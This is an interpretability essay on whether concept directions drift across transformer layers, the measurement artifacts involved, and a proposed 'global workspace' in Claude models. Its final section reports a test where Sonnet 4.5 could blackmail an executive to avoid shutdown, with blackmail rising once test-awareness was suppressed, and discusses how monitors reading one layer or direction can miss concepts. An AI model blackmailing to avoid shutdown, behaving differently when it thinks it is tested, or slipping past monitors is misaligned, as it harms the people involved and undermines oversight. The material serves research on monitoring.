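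Martins and Dunn say this challenges the strict division into language-specific and language-neutral layers. It does, but it is also compatible with concepts being shared across languages. Suppose each sentence vector has a content part of length 3, spread evenly over the model's 2,048 dimensions, and a language part of length 1 at right angles to it. A sentence and its translation then have a cosine of 0.9, while two unrelated sentences in the same language have a cosine of 0.1. Nearly every sentence is still closest to its own language's average, because averaging a language's sentences cancels their varied content and leaves the language part.

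The classifier may also rely partly on scripts and tokens. It was almost perfect for Thai, the only language in the data written in Thai script, but scored only 0.74 to 0.77 for Hindi, which shares a script with several other languages. Since token identity can still be decoded from late layers, the input language could be too, even if those layers don't use it.

### What happens to the concept's direction

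The change from English to Chinese near the output doesn't require the concept to drift. In the earlier example, if late layers add z to the neutral vector c, the score for "花" rises from 0.5 to 1.37 while the score for "flower" stays at 0.8. This changes the top word but not the component along c. If the middle layers used English instead, the late layers might also have to cancel e, but they could still leave c unchanged. Near the input, early blocks can read different word embeddings and write the same concept vector without rotating the embeddings towards each other.

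*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis (2025)* suggests that this last step can fail even when the model has the right concept. It finds that intermediate layers often contain the correct answer in a language other than the target, and attributes poor output in many languages to a failed translation at the end.

Some evidence suggests that part of a concept keeps its direction through the middle layers. In Wendler and colleagues' largest model, the lens decoded English words along the same output directions from layer 41 to layer 70. If the relevant content had turned by Oskin's 29 degrees per layer in unrelated planes, its cosine with its starting direction would have fallen to about 0.02 over that span. But the blocks may have kept writing the English word directions again. The lens also captures only part of the vector, so the rest of the concept could still have drifted.

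Wu and colleagues also found that output directions can affect what the model writes when added in the middle of the network. In Python, "range(end)" counts from 0, while "range(start, end)" also specifies where to begin. At layer 17 of Llama 2, they added the output direction for "start" minus the one for "end" just after the opening bracket. In up to 67% of 159 cases, the model wrote "0," before the original argument. It didn't write the word "start", so later blocks must have used the added direction rather than just passing it to the decoder.

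Dumas and colleagues' averaged vectors could be used to measure how a concept's direction drifts across layers, separately from the words for it. They always patched each vector into the layer it came from, but one could also add the vector from layer 10 at layer 15. Another option is to subtract each layer's average over all concepts, then compute the cosines between a concept's averaged vectors at different layers.

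### Languages and concepts that share less

The degree of sharing varies between languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* compared Llama 3 8B's representations of 1,000 questions in each of five languages. The languages formed separate groups in the early layers, converged towards the middle and separated again near the output. Japanese and Korean never fully joined the shared group. Using the Gaussian method, Bayazit and colleagues found that the languages stayed apart through almost all of OLMo-2, with no clear mixing stage.

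Most of the patching evidence also comes from simple, concrete words with obvious translations. Dumas and colleagues didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. A model may have no shared direction for such a concept, or may build one from several more common concepts.

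## Telling real drift from artifacts of measurement

How much English Bayazit and colleagues found in a model's middle layers depended on which method they used, and measurements of drift also depend on method. Noisy estimates, or two dictionaries that describe a feature differently, can make its direction seem to turn when it doesn't. Real turning can be hidden if both estimates share something unrelated to the feature. Researchers can correct for most of these errors because they can calculate or measure them.

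### Noise in the estimates

An estimated direction points partly along the true direction and partly along noise. Let r_A be the cosine between the estimate and the true direction at layer A, and r_B the same cosine at layer B. If the errors at the two layers are independent, then in a space with many dimensions they are nearly at right angles to each other and to both true directions. This gives

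measured cosine ≈ r_A r_B × true cosine

Two independent estimates of a feature's direction at layer A each have cosine r_A with the true direction, so their cosine with each other is r_A², the layer's noise floor. Dividing the measured cosine between layers A and B by √(floor_A × floor_B) therefore recovers the true cosine. Henry's mean cosine is 0.285 and the floor is 0.970 at both layers, so the corrected cosine is 0.285 / 0.970 = 0.29. Noise of this size explains almost none of the drift.

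The floor may be lower at the entry layer, where the concept is only starting to form, but for noise alone to produce a cosine of 0.285, the cosine between two estimates at that layer would have to be only 0.08. Splitting the texts at the entry layer as well as at the peak would show whether it is that low.

The correction fails if both estimates use the same texts, because the skip path carries the peculiarities of those texts forward with the concept. Suppose a concept's direction turns 90 degrees between two layers, from u to v, and both estimates contain the same error n, with a squared length of 0.5. The estimates u + n and v + n have a cosine of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Dividing by the floor of 0.67 raises this to 0.5, although the true cosine is 0. Using half of the texts to estimate the direction at one layer and the rest for the other layer removes the shared error.

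Splitting the data doesn't reveal a bias that both halves share. If the sarcastic texts are also longer than the others, the direction estimated from each half will mix sarcasm with length. If the length signal fades with depth, this estimated direction will rotate even if the direction for sarcasm stays the same. Ruling this out requires a second set of texts in which length and sarcasm are unrelated.

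### The best of many random matches

A search for a latent's best match reports the highest of thousands of cosines, so its chance level is higher than that of a single pair. The cosine of two random directions is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the probability of exceeding t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among m random directions, about one exceeds t when t = √(2 ln m). The best cosine is therefore about

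√(2 ln m / d)

For 65,536 latents in 768 dimensions, this is 0.17.

The formula assumes that the directions spread evenly over all dimensions. If they filled only 25 dimensions, as the activations did in some layers of Oskin's models, the best of 65,536 random directions would reach a cosine of about 0.7, a common threshold for a match. Decoder vectors seem to spread much more widely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that groups of GPT-2 decoder vectors had an effective dimension between 59% and 81% of the stream's 768. Even at 59%, the best random match would reach a cosine of only about 0.22. To find this chance level for a particular dictionary, one can draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as its decoder vectors and repeat the search.

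### A component that all directions share

Two directions can also have a high cosine because of a shared component unrelated to the concept. Suppose half of every direction's squared length lies along the same outlier coordinate, with the same sign, and the remaining components are all orthogonal to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, regardless of what they represent or which layers they come from. A few large activations distort CKA in much the same way.

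Comparing unrelated concepts across the same two layers shows whether a high cosine is specific to one concept. If the truth direction at layer 10 has a cosine of 0.5 with the truth direction at layer 20, but also 0.5 with the sentiment direction at layer 20, the match between the truth directions is not evidence that truth kept its direction. Subtracting the average direction over many concepts at each layer removes the component they share. Repeating the comparison without the outlier coordinates shows how much of the agreement came from them.

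### Two dictionaries for the same layer

Training an SAE twice on the same activations gives two different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

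Many of the latents without a counterpart still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A latent can therefore seem like a real feature and still be missing from the next SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent of one SAE had a counterpart in the other 95, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the SAEs had half as many latents and the test ignored encoder vectors. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the shares changed with depth:

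| Model | Layer | In at most 5% of runs | In at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

In GPT-2, dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained with different seeds share fewer latents in early layers than in later ones, though the pattern was less regular in Pythia-160M. A low match rate between early layers may therefore reflect unreliable dictionaries rather than fast drift. GPT-2 latents that reappeared across seeds were also much more likely to have a match at the next layer. But dictionary instability doesn't easily explain why Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover in GPT-2's later layers, although they used different SAEs and matched latents by activity.

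As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never reappeared fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Removing these latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, so a plain count of unmatched latents exaggerates how much of a layer's content has changed.

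Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of the space. They illustrate this with 32-dimensional artificial data, where 80 features point in generic directions and 20 lie in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered much of the plane but divided it differently. In GPT-2, the subspace spanned by one seed's unstable latents also described those of another seed well.

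Comparing subspaces would avoid counting such differences as drift, but the overlap must be compared with the overlap expected by chance. A fixed subspace of 450 dimensions out of 768 contains on average 59% of a random vector's squared length, so only overlap well above 59% is evidence of a match.

A shared seed causes the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the public collection Balagansky and colleagues used for SAE Match, started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think the successful matches between layers probably depend on this. If latent 709 starts from the same vector in two SAEs and training only partly changes it, the two versions will resemble each other even if the layers don't. Counting how many matched pairs share a latent number would test this, since only about one pair in 16,384 would match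 that way by chance.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, study a kind of instability within a single SAE. They put up to five adjectives before a noun and recorded which latents were active on the noun. In language models, some of the noun's latents switched off, and the changes in the active set didn't match how much people would say the concept had changed. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the latents for "shovel" to stay on while others join them. SAEs could behave this way on artificial data.

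Later layers also add context to a token, so a latent can switch off there without drift. Bolik and colleagues look at a latent's input before the nonlinearity to find out why it switched off. An input near zero suggests that the token's vector no longer points along the latent's encoder direction, and a strongly negative input suggests that something is suppressing the latent.

### Splitting, absorption and shrinking decoders

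Dictionaries can also divide the same features differently. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. Suppose layer 10's SAE has one latent for dogs, while layer 11's has one for dogs in stories and another for dogs in veterinary advice. Suppose also that each new latent is the sum of the old dog vector, of length 1, and a perpendicular, context-specific vector of length 1.2. Each then has a cosine similarity of 1/√2.44, or about 0.64, with the old latent. Both fall below a matching threshold of 0.7, so the dog feature seems to have disappeared.

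In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), with one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". Suppose layer 10's SAE activates both on the word "lion", with perpendicular unit vectors s for the letter and l for the animal. Layer 11's SAE uses one active latent instead of two, with direction (l + s)/√2, and its general latent does not activate on this word. The cosine between the two layers' "lion" latents is 0.71, which looks like a 45-degree rotation, although neither l nor s has moved.

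To check for splitting and absorption, one can try to rebuild the earlier decoder vector from two or three later ones. In the absorption example, subtracting s from √2 times the new "lion" vector gives l exactly. The rebuild has to use only a few vectors, because a large dictionary can rebuild any direction. Absorption probably isn't the main reason that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their feed-forward SAEs, though they caution that the existing test for absorption was used mostly on the residual stream.

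Crosscoders have a related problem. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on a base model and its chat-tuned version. The sparsity penalty made some latents look exclusive to the chat model although the base model also represented the concept. Either the penalty had shrunk the base model's decoder vector to zero, or the crosscoder had learned separate latents for the two models.

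The same penalty applies to crosscoders that span layers. If a latent has activation 1 and its feature has length a at some layer, a decoder vector of length n adds (a − n)² + λn to the loss. The best length is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of length 1 at layer 5 and 0.15 at layer 10 gets decoder vectors of length 0.8 and 0, so it seems absent from layer 10. The crosscoder could also use a separate latent for the feature at each layer, since merging them doesn't lower the penalty.

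Minder and colleagues check for such artifacts by fitting a multiple of the chat model's decoder vector to the base model's activations. When comparing layers, the feature's direction may have changed, so it is better to fit a new vector that predicts the later layer's residual stream from the latent's activation. If that vector predicts the stream on new tokens better than chance, something related to the feature is still there, and the angle between the new and old vectors estimates the drift.

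### Subtracting the disagreement between seeds

Disagreement between SAEs at different layers can be evidence of drift only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between SAEs at the same layer. Suppose 60% of the latents at layer 10 have a match at layer 11, and 65% of the latents in one layer-11 SAE have a match in another layer-11 SAE trained with a different seed. Then 40% of latents are unmatched between layers, but 35% are unmatched even within the same layer, so only the remaining 5 percentage points could be evidence of drift.

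Suppose a layer-11 SAE finds any given feature with probability p, and a share s of layer 10's features keep their directions. The match rate between layers is then ps. If p = 0.65 and ps = 0.60, s is about 0.92, so about 8% of features have drifted. This is slightly more than the 5-point gap between p and ps, but much less than the 40% we would get by counting every unmatched feature as drifted. The calculation assumes that features that drift are as easy to find as those that don't.

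Comparisons within a layer and between layers need the same dictionary size, sparsity, training data and matching rule, and each dictionary needs a different seed. Both comparisons also need several pairs of seeds to show how much the match rate varies. If match rates within layer 11 ranged from 59% to 71%, a rate of 60% between layers would be within the variation seen without changing layers.

Similar match rates don't rule out drift, because two directions can be 45 degrees apart and still pass a threshold of 0.7. The cosines of the matched pairs are more informative. If they averaged 0.95 between seeds and 0.80 between layers (again invented numbers), the noise correction would give 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, a turn of about 33 degrees.

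With enough SAEs at each layer, one can check individual latents instead of relying on averages. A latent that appears in nearly every layer-10 run but matches nothing in any layer-11 run must have turned, split or disappeared. Kendiukhov's match rate of 2 to 3% in Geneformer is far below the agreement between seeds in any of these language models. But Kendiukhov's SAEs had only half as much training as the least-trained SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, so their agreement between seeds could also be very low.

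### Why separate models need a rotation

These comparisons retrain the SAE and keep the model fixed, while *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compares SAEs from separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. One copy's SAE fails on another copy's activations until a rotation aligns them. Yet at intermediate layers, the best cosine matches between the copies' SAE decoders averaged 0.91 to 0.93, which would normally suggest that the copies learned the same features. The paper concludes that the decoders align while the encoder reads from a rotated frame.

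It's hard to see how both findings could be true of the copies' features. If a random rotation separates two copies' frames, it should also separate their decoder vectors. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, each vector's closest match in the other copy would then have a cosine of around 0.18. The SAEs could have cosines above 0.9 whatever the models had learned if they started from the same random weights and changed little during training, but the paper doesn't report whether they shared a starting point. Comparing each decoder with its initial weights would show how much it changed.

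The improved reconstruction is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a small model trained to track brackets, the SAEs explained 94 to 98% of the variance of artificial Gaussian vectors that matched the real ones in mean and covariance, so an SAE can reconstruct vectors well without finding any real features. A stricter test is whether a latent is active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, so the rotation recovers some shared features, but far from all. The largest model in McCann's post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, is Pythia-70m, and McCann invites others to test models with over 10 billion parameters.

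Rotating one model's vectors to fit another's corrects for an arbitrary choice of basis, but the layers of a single model already share a basis. Rotating layer 10's vectors to fit layer 14 therefore removes some of the drift we want to measure. If an SAE from layer 10 works on layer 14 only after this rotation, its failure without the rotation is evidence of drift. Reporting results with and without the rotation separates a rotation shared by all features from changes in individual features.

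### Random directions as a control for depth

The number of layers left after the one being studied can also produce a trend that looks like a change in the features. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of SAE latents add up. If they do, and removing one latent lowers a score by 1 while removing another lowers it by 2, removing both should lower it by 3. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the contributions of the 16 most active latents at one layer, then measured how much of the variation in the model's response was not explained by the sum of the individual effects.

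One study followed three tasks across the layers of three models. In eight of nine comparisons, the unexplained share was smaller at a late layer than at an early one. This could mean that later latents are more independent of one another.

As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them. The mixtures spanned the same subspace and had the same total, so removing all 16 still had exactly the same effect. For the mixtures too, the unexplained share fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons. They conclude that part of the trend comes from the computation remaining after the layer. But the SAE latents had a smaller unexplained share than the mixtures in all 33 comparisons at individual layers, so the choice of directions also matters.

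Steering and patching studies could use the experiment's control, random mixtures of the active latents, though the experiment itself doesn't measure drift. If a latent's effect weakens with depth and the mixtures' effects weaken as fast, the trend isn't evidence that the latent's direction changed meaning. Mixtures are a stricter control than random directions from the whole residual stream, because many of those would lie mostly in a subspace where the model's activations hardly vary.

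### What a claim of drift should report

The controls that a claim needs depend on its evidence. At a minimum, it should report these:

| Evidence of drift | Controls |
|---|---|
| Low cosine between a concept's directions | Agreement between independent estimates at both layers, with different texts for each layer, and cosines between unrelated concepts |
| SAE latents without a match at another layer | Match rates between several seeds at the later layer, the chance level of a best match, and a check for splitting and absorption |
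| A crosscoder latent that vanishes or turns | A direct fit of each layer's activations to the latent's activity, tested on new tokens |
| A probe or SAE that fails at another layer | The same test after rescaling the activations, and again after a rotation fitted on other texts |
| An effect that changes with depth | The same measurement with random mixtures of the active features, in fixed proportion to the stream's norm |

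## What drift means for the idea of a shared workspace

Drift that remains after these controls doesn't stop later layers from using a feature. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as a memory that every layer reads and writes. This description combines two claims. The weaker claim, shared access, is that any layer can read what earlier layers wrote. The stronger claim, a shared code, is that a direction means the same thing to every layer that reads it. Shared access can hold even if the code changes with depth.

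### Access without a common code

Shared access follows almost directly from the architecture. The skip path carries every write forward, so a later block can read it unless a block in between cancels it. But the later block doesn't have to read the same direction as earlier ones, because each block has its own reading weights, which training fits to whatever the stream contains at that depth.

Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose a feature has length 1 along u at layer 10 and has turned 60 degrees by layer 20, to 0.5u + 0.87v. A layer-10 neuron with input weights u gets an input of 1 from the feature. If we moved this neuron to layer 20, it would get 0.5 and might stay below its threshold. Layer 20's own neurons can learn the weights 0.5u + 0.87v and also get an input of 1. Both layers have full access to the feature, but it is represented by a different direction in each.

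Gurnee and colleagues give a reason to expect a shared code. With a common format, a model can write an intermediate result once and read it in many places. If blocks 11 to 30 all use a feature, one write along u is enough, provided they all read u. This reason is strong for a network that uses the same weights at every step, because every step reads the same directions. It is weaker for an ordinary transformer, which has separate weights for each layer.

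### A band of layers that resembles a workspace

The idea of a shared workspace comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which information becomes conscious when it enters a small channel that many specialised brain systems can read. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence of a similar channel in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied lens vectors, the directions that the Jacobian lens (described earlier) assigns to tokens at each layer. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, combinations of lens vectors could describe any activation. They therefore considered only positive combinations of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, and called the set of these combinations the J-space.

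Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens vectors of 25 evenly spaced layers using CKA. The layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third of the network, a long middle block and a short final one. Other measures changed at similar depths. In the middle block, for example, the lens's top word tended to stay the same across neighbouring token positions, while in the last layers it became the model's next-token prediction. They place the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, but caution that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper.

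These measures all use the lens, so the band might begin where the lens starts to work rather than where the model changes. To avoid this problem, one experiment replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured which country's activation the result was closer to. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country's to the other's as the mixture changed. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one and then switched abruptly to the other. This suggests a real change in the model at that depth. But each layer's activation was compared with activations from the same layer, so the result doesn't show whether the code stays the same from layer to layer.

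At a typical position in the band, about 25 lens vectors were active above chance. They explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions did. So even if the code for the J-space stayed constant across layers, most of the residual stream could still drift.

Feed-forward blocks inside the band respond unusually strongly to lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fed each vector to the next layer's block and divided the length of the output by the typical length for random directions. The ratio was about 1 before the band, rose to roughly 10 inside it and fell again near the end. For the directions that individual feed-forward neurons write, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout.

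But the length of an output doesn't show its direction. A block that reads v and writes more of v could have the same ratio as one that reads v and writes the concept along a new direction, which would be drift. The test also pairs each vector only with the next block. Feeding a vector from 40% depth to blocks at 60% and 80% would be a better test of a shared code.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that relay lens vectors between token positions. A head scored well if its output vector was long and pointed more towards the original token's lens vector than towards other tokens'. The best 1% of heads in the band relayed lens vectors much better than the best heads for any comparison set relayed the vectors in that set. Silencing the best lens-vector heads replaced 33% of the lens's top 25 words at the most affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads. It changed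 the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

One comparison set contained the same lens vectors after a random rotation. The rotation preserved all the angles between them, so the two sets have a CKA of 1, but no heads relayed the rotated vectors nearly as well as the originals. The components that read the J-space depend on its directions, which CKA does not measure.

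### Do the directions stay the same within the band?

The middle block in the CKA grid is therefore weak evidence for a shared code. It would look the same whether the lens vectors kept their directions across those layers or all rotated together by 90 degrees.

The comparison with the logit lens gives more direct evidence, because a token's logit lens direction is the same at every layer and can serve as a fixed reference. As described earlier, the cosine between the two lenses' directions for a token rose from near 0 to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% depth. This means the angle between them fell from about 90 degrees to 46, so a typical lens vector must have turned by at least 44 degrees. It may have turned further, because a vector can rotate around the reference without changing its angle to it.

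This counts against a constant code in the lower part of the band. It doesn't mean that the model rotated what earlier layers wrote, since copying also changes lens vectors, as explained earlier. Gurnee and colleagues don't assume a constant code either, since they present the Jacobian lens as a way to correct for changes in representation between layers.

A simple test would be to compute the cosine between each token's lens vectors at two depths and compare it with the cosines between different tokens' vectors. This is easy with the ready-made lenses for open models.

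### Swapping one concept for another

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They removed the activation's component along the chosen item's lens vector and added an equal component along another item's vector. In 88% of trials, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

They also estimated each concept's vector without the lens, using the average activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a part inside the J-space, with only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. After scaling both to the same length, they repeated the swap with each. They ran a similar experiment on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, where success meant that the answer matching the new concept became the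 most likely one:

| Direction of the swap | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens components held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The small J-space part of a concept vector has most of the effect on the answer, so the cosine between a concept's directions at two layers could be misleading. Suppose 7% of the vector's squared length is inside the J-space and the rest is at right angles to it. If only the J-space part turned by 90 degrees, the cosine would still be 0.93. If only the rest turned by 90 degrees, the cosine would be 0.07. Henry's low cosines for named concepts therefore don't rule out stable J-space directions, nor would high cosines guarantee them. Measuring the two parts separately would show whether the J-space directions are stable.

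Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap could change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the swap would have affected at most one answer.

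That argument works for copies in different directions at the same layer, but not for copies at different layers. The researchers made the swap across a band of layers, using each layer's own lens vectors. If the model read the capital from one direction at 45% depth and the currency from another at 60%, the swap would have changed both directions. The experiment shows that many tasks can use the same concept, but not that the model reads it along the same direction for all of them.

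Another experiment suggests that a concept's role changes within the band. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. They then asked the model to name either the concept or something else in the same category. Removing the concept's lens vectors from late workspace layers made the model less likely to name it under both instructions. Removing them from early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept when asked, but made it name the concept about five times as often when asked for something else. The early vectors seem to help the model avoid saying the word, while the late ones seem to help it say the word. The vectors differ between layers, so the change in role could come from their directions or from which blocks remain to process them.

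### Objections to the workspace account

Anthropic invited commentaries from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, welcome the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) but list several differences from the brain. They discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, which ran new analyses in response.

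They objected that the first draft hadn't shown ignition, the abrupt, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. The mixed-country experiment now provides some evidence for it. They also pointed out that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items that human working memory is usually thought to hold. They suspected that many of the 25 were redundant.

Tests with word lists support that suspicion. When the model read unrelated words, only about six of them appeared among the lens's top 25 words anywhere in the band, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared early on, including words the model hadn't read yet. The 25 vectors may therefore describe only one or two ideas. The unrelated words that appeared also varied by layer, which suggests that different layers emphasise different content. These results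 don't rule out shared access, because a word that drops out of the top 25 may still be in the stream.

The brain's structure raises two further objections. Global workspace theory predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else. The brain also sustains workspace content through loops, but while a transformer processes a token, information moves only upwards through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth could partly substitute for these loops, because successive layers can carry out successive steps.

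The lack of loops in a transformer's forward pass also weakens the case for a shared code. A loop returns content to circuits that have already processed it, so those circuits must still be able to read it. A transformer block never receives the results of later layers' work on the same token, so later layers can change the code without affecting what earlier layers can read.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the upper boundary of the workspace after looking at the data. In the early workspace layers, feed-forward blocks amplified some sparse autoencoder directions even more than they amplified lens vectors, which suggests that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses there. Part of the 44-degree turn could therefore be error in the lens.

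Replications on open models had mixed results, so it's unclear whether smaller models have a similar workspace. This makes it hard to combine Gurnee and colleagues' results with those of the most direct experiments on frames, which used models the size of GPT-2 small.

### Training a model with an imposed frame

The quarter-turn that Oskin inserted into the residual stream, described earlier, tests whether a model can work when its frame changes abruptly. During training, a penalty pushed the first six layers away from the output directions and the last six towards them. Some models had only this penalty, and others also had the rotation between the two halves. The dense version mixed all coordinates, while the sparse version only exchanged neighbouring coordinates and flipped some signs. LAMBADA measures how often a model predicts the last word of a passage, and perplexity measures prediction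 error, so lower is better:

| Training | Usable models | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 |
| Penalty only | 2 of 8 | 0.161–0.237 | 20.6–33.0 |
| Penalty and dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 |
| Penalty and sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 |
| Penalty, rotation and prescribed axes | 7 of 8 | 0.265 | 19.5 |

The models that trained successfully with a rotation performed about as well as ordinary ones, and the choice of rotation made no clear difference across 25 runs with 13 rotations. This suggests that a model doesn't need a constant frame, since it can learn to work with a change. But inserting the rotation into a finished model turned the final state 83 degrees away from the output direction, because trained weights depend on the frame they learned.

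The architecture makes the first result less surprising. We can multiply all of an ordinary model's vectors before the midpoint by Rᵀ and adjust the weights of those layers to match. Inserting R at the midpoint then restores the original vectors, so the model computes the same function. R performs the step that the skip path couldn't in the earlier proof that all layers share one basis. Oskin's models can't use this solution exactly, mainly because they use the same matrix for the input embedding and the unembedding. Still, the two halves could share a code apart from the known rotation R.

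The turning Oskin found where no rotation was inserted is better evidence against a constant code. It was 29.0 degrees per layer in ordinary models and 28.7 within the first half of models with the inserted rotation.

In the study in the table's last row, Oskin also chose a set of axes at random and trained the first six layers with a penalty on correlations between activations along different axes. Squared correlations were 3 to 28 times smaller for these axes than for comparison axes, and perplexity rose only slightly. Oskin suggests that giving several models the same axes would make them directly comparable. But the penalty doesn't determine what each axis represents. A concept could move from one axis to another between layers, or lie on different axes in two models, without creating any correlations.

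These experiments used one 125-million-parameter architecture and one training corpus. The averages leave out failed runs, so they show only that models can do well with an imposed frame when training succeeds. The success rates are also uncertain because there were so few runs. If the dense rotation made no difference, an advantage at least as large as the observed 7 in 8 over 5 in 9 would still occur by chance about 18% of the time.

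The benchmarks may also miss the abilities that depend most on a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the J-space's most active content left much ordinary text prediction intact but reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Oskin's benchmarks, which measure word prediction and grammar, showed no effect from a different intervention that cut the early layers' effective dimensions from about 25 to 14. Equal scores therefore don't rule out some loss of multi-step reasoning.

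### Combining weights and monitoring a direction

Drift makes it harder to infer connections between distant layers from their weights. Virtual weights, the product W_inW_out described earlier, measure only the direct path between two layers. Suppose layer 5 writes u, layer 12 reads u and adds 2v, and layer 30 reads only v. The direct product is 0, although the feature reaches layer 30 with a strength of 2. The opposite error can also occur. If layer 12 cancels u and layer 30 reads u, the direct product is 1, although the feature doesn't reach layer 30. To include the layers in between, one can measure how a small change at layer 5 affects the stream just before layer 30, then apply layer 30's reading weights to the resulting change.

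Drift between layers affects a monitor only if it reads a direction at a different layer from the one where researchers found it. Suppose texts with and without a concept are four standard deviations apart along the concept's direction, and the monitor's threshold gives false alarms on 1% of texts without the concept. The monitor then catches 95% of texts with the concept. If the concept's direction turns by 29 degrees and nothing else changes, the monitor catches 88%. After a 60-degree turn, it catches 37%.

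A monitor that reads only one layer could miss a concept that is prominent at another, even if it uses a correct direction. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate result 21 first at around 71% of Opus 4.5's depth. It ranked 42 first about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Reading several layers with a separate direction for each avoids both this problem and drift, and the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer.

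Interventions on several layers raise the same issue. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" at every workspace layer, using each layer's own vectors. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Repeating the experiment using one layer's vectors at every layer would show how much drift matters in practice.

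A monitor based on lens vectors can also miss information that the model uses outside the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish. They caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.
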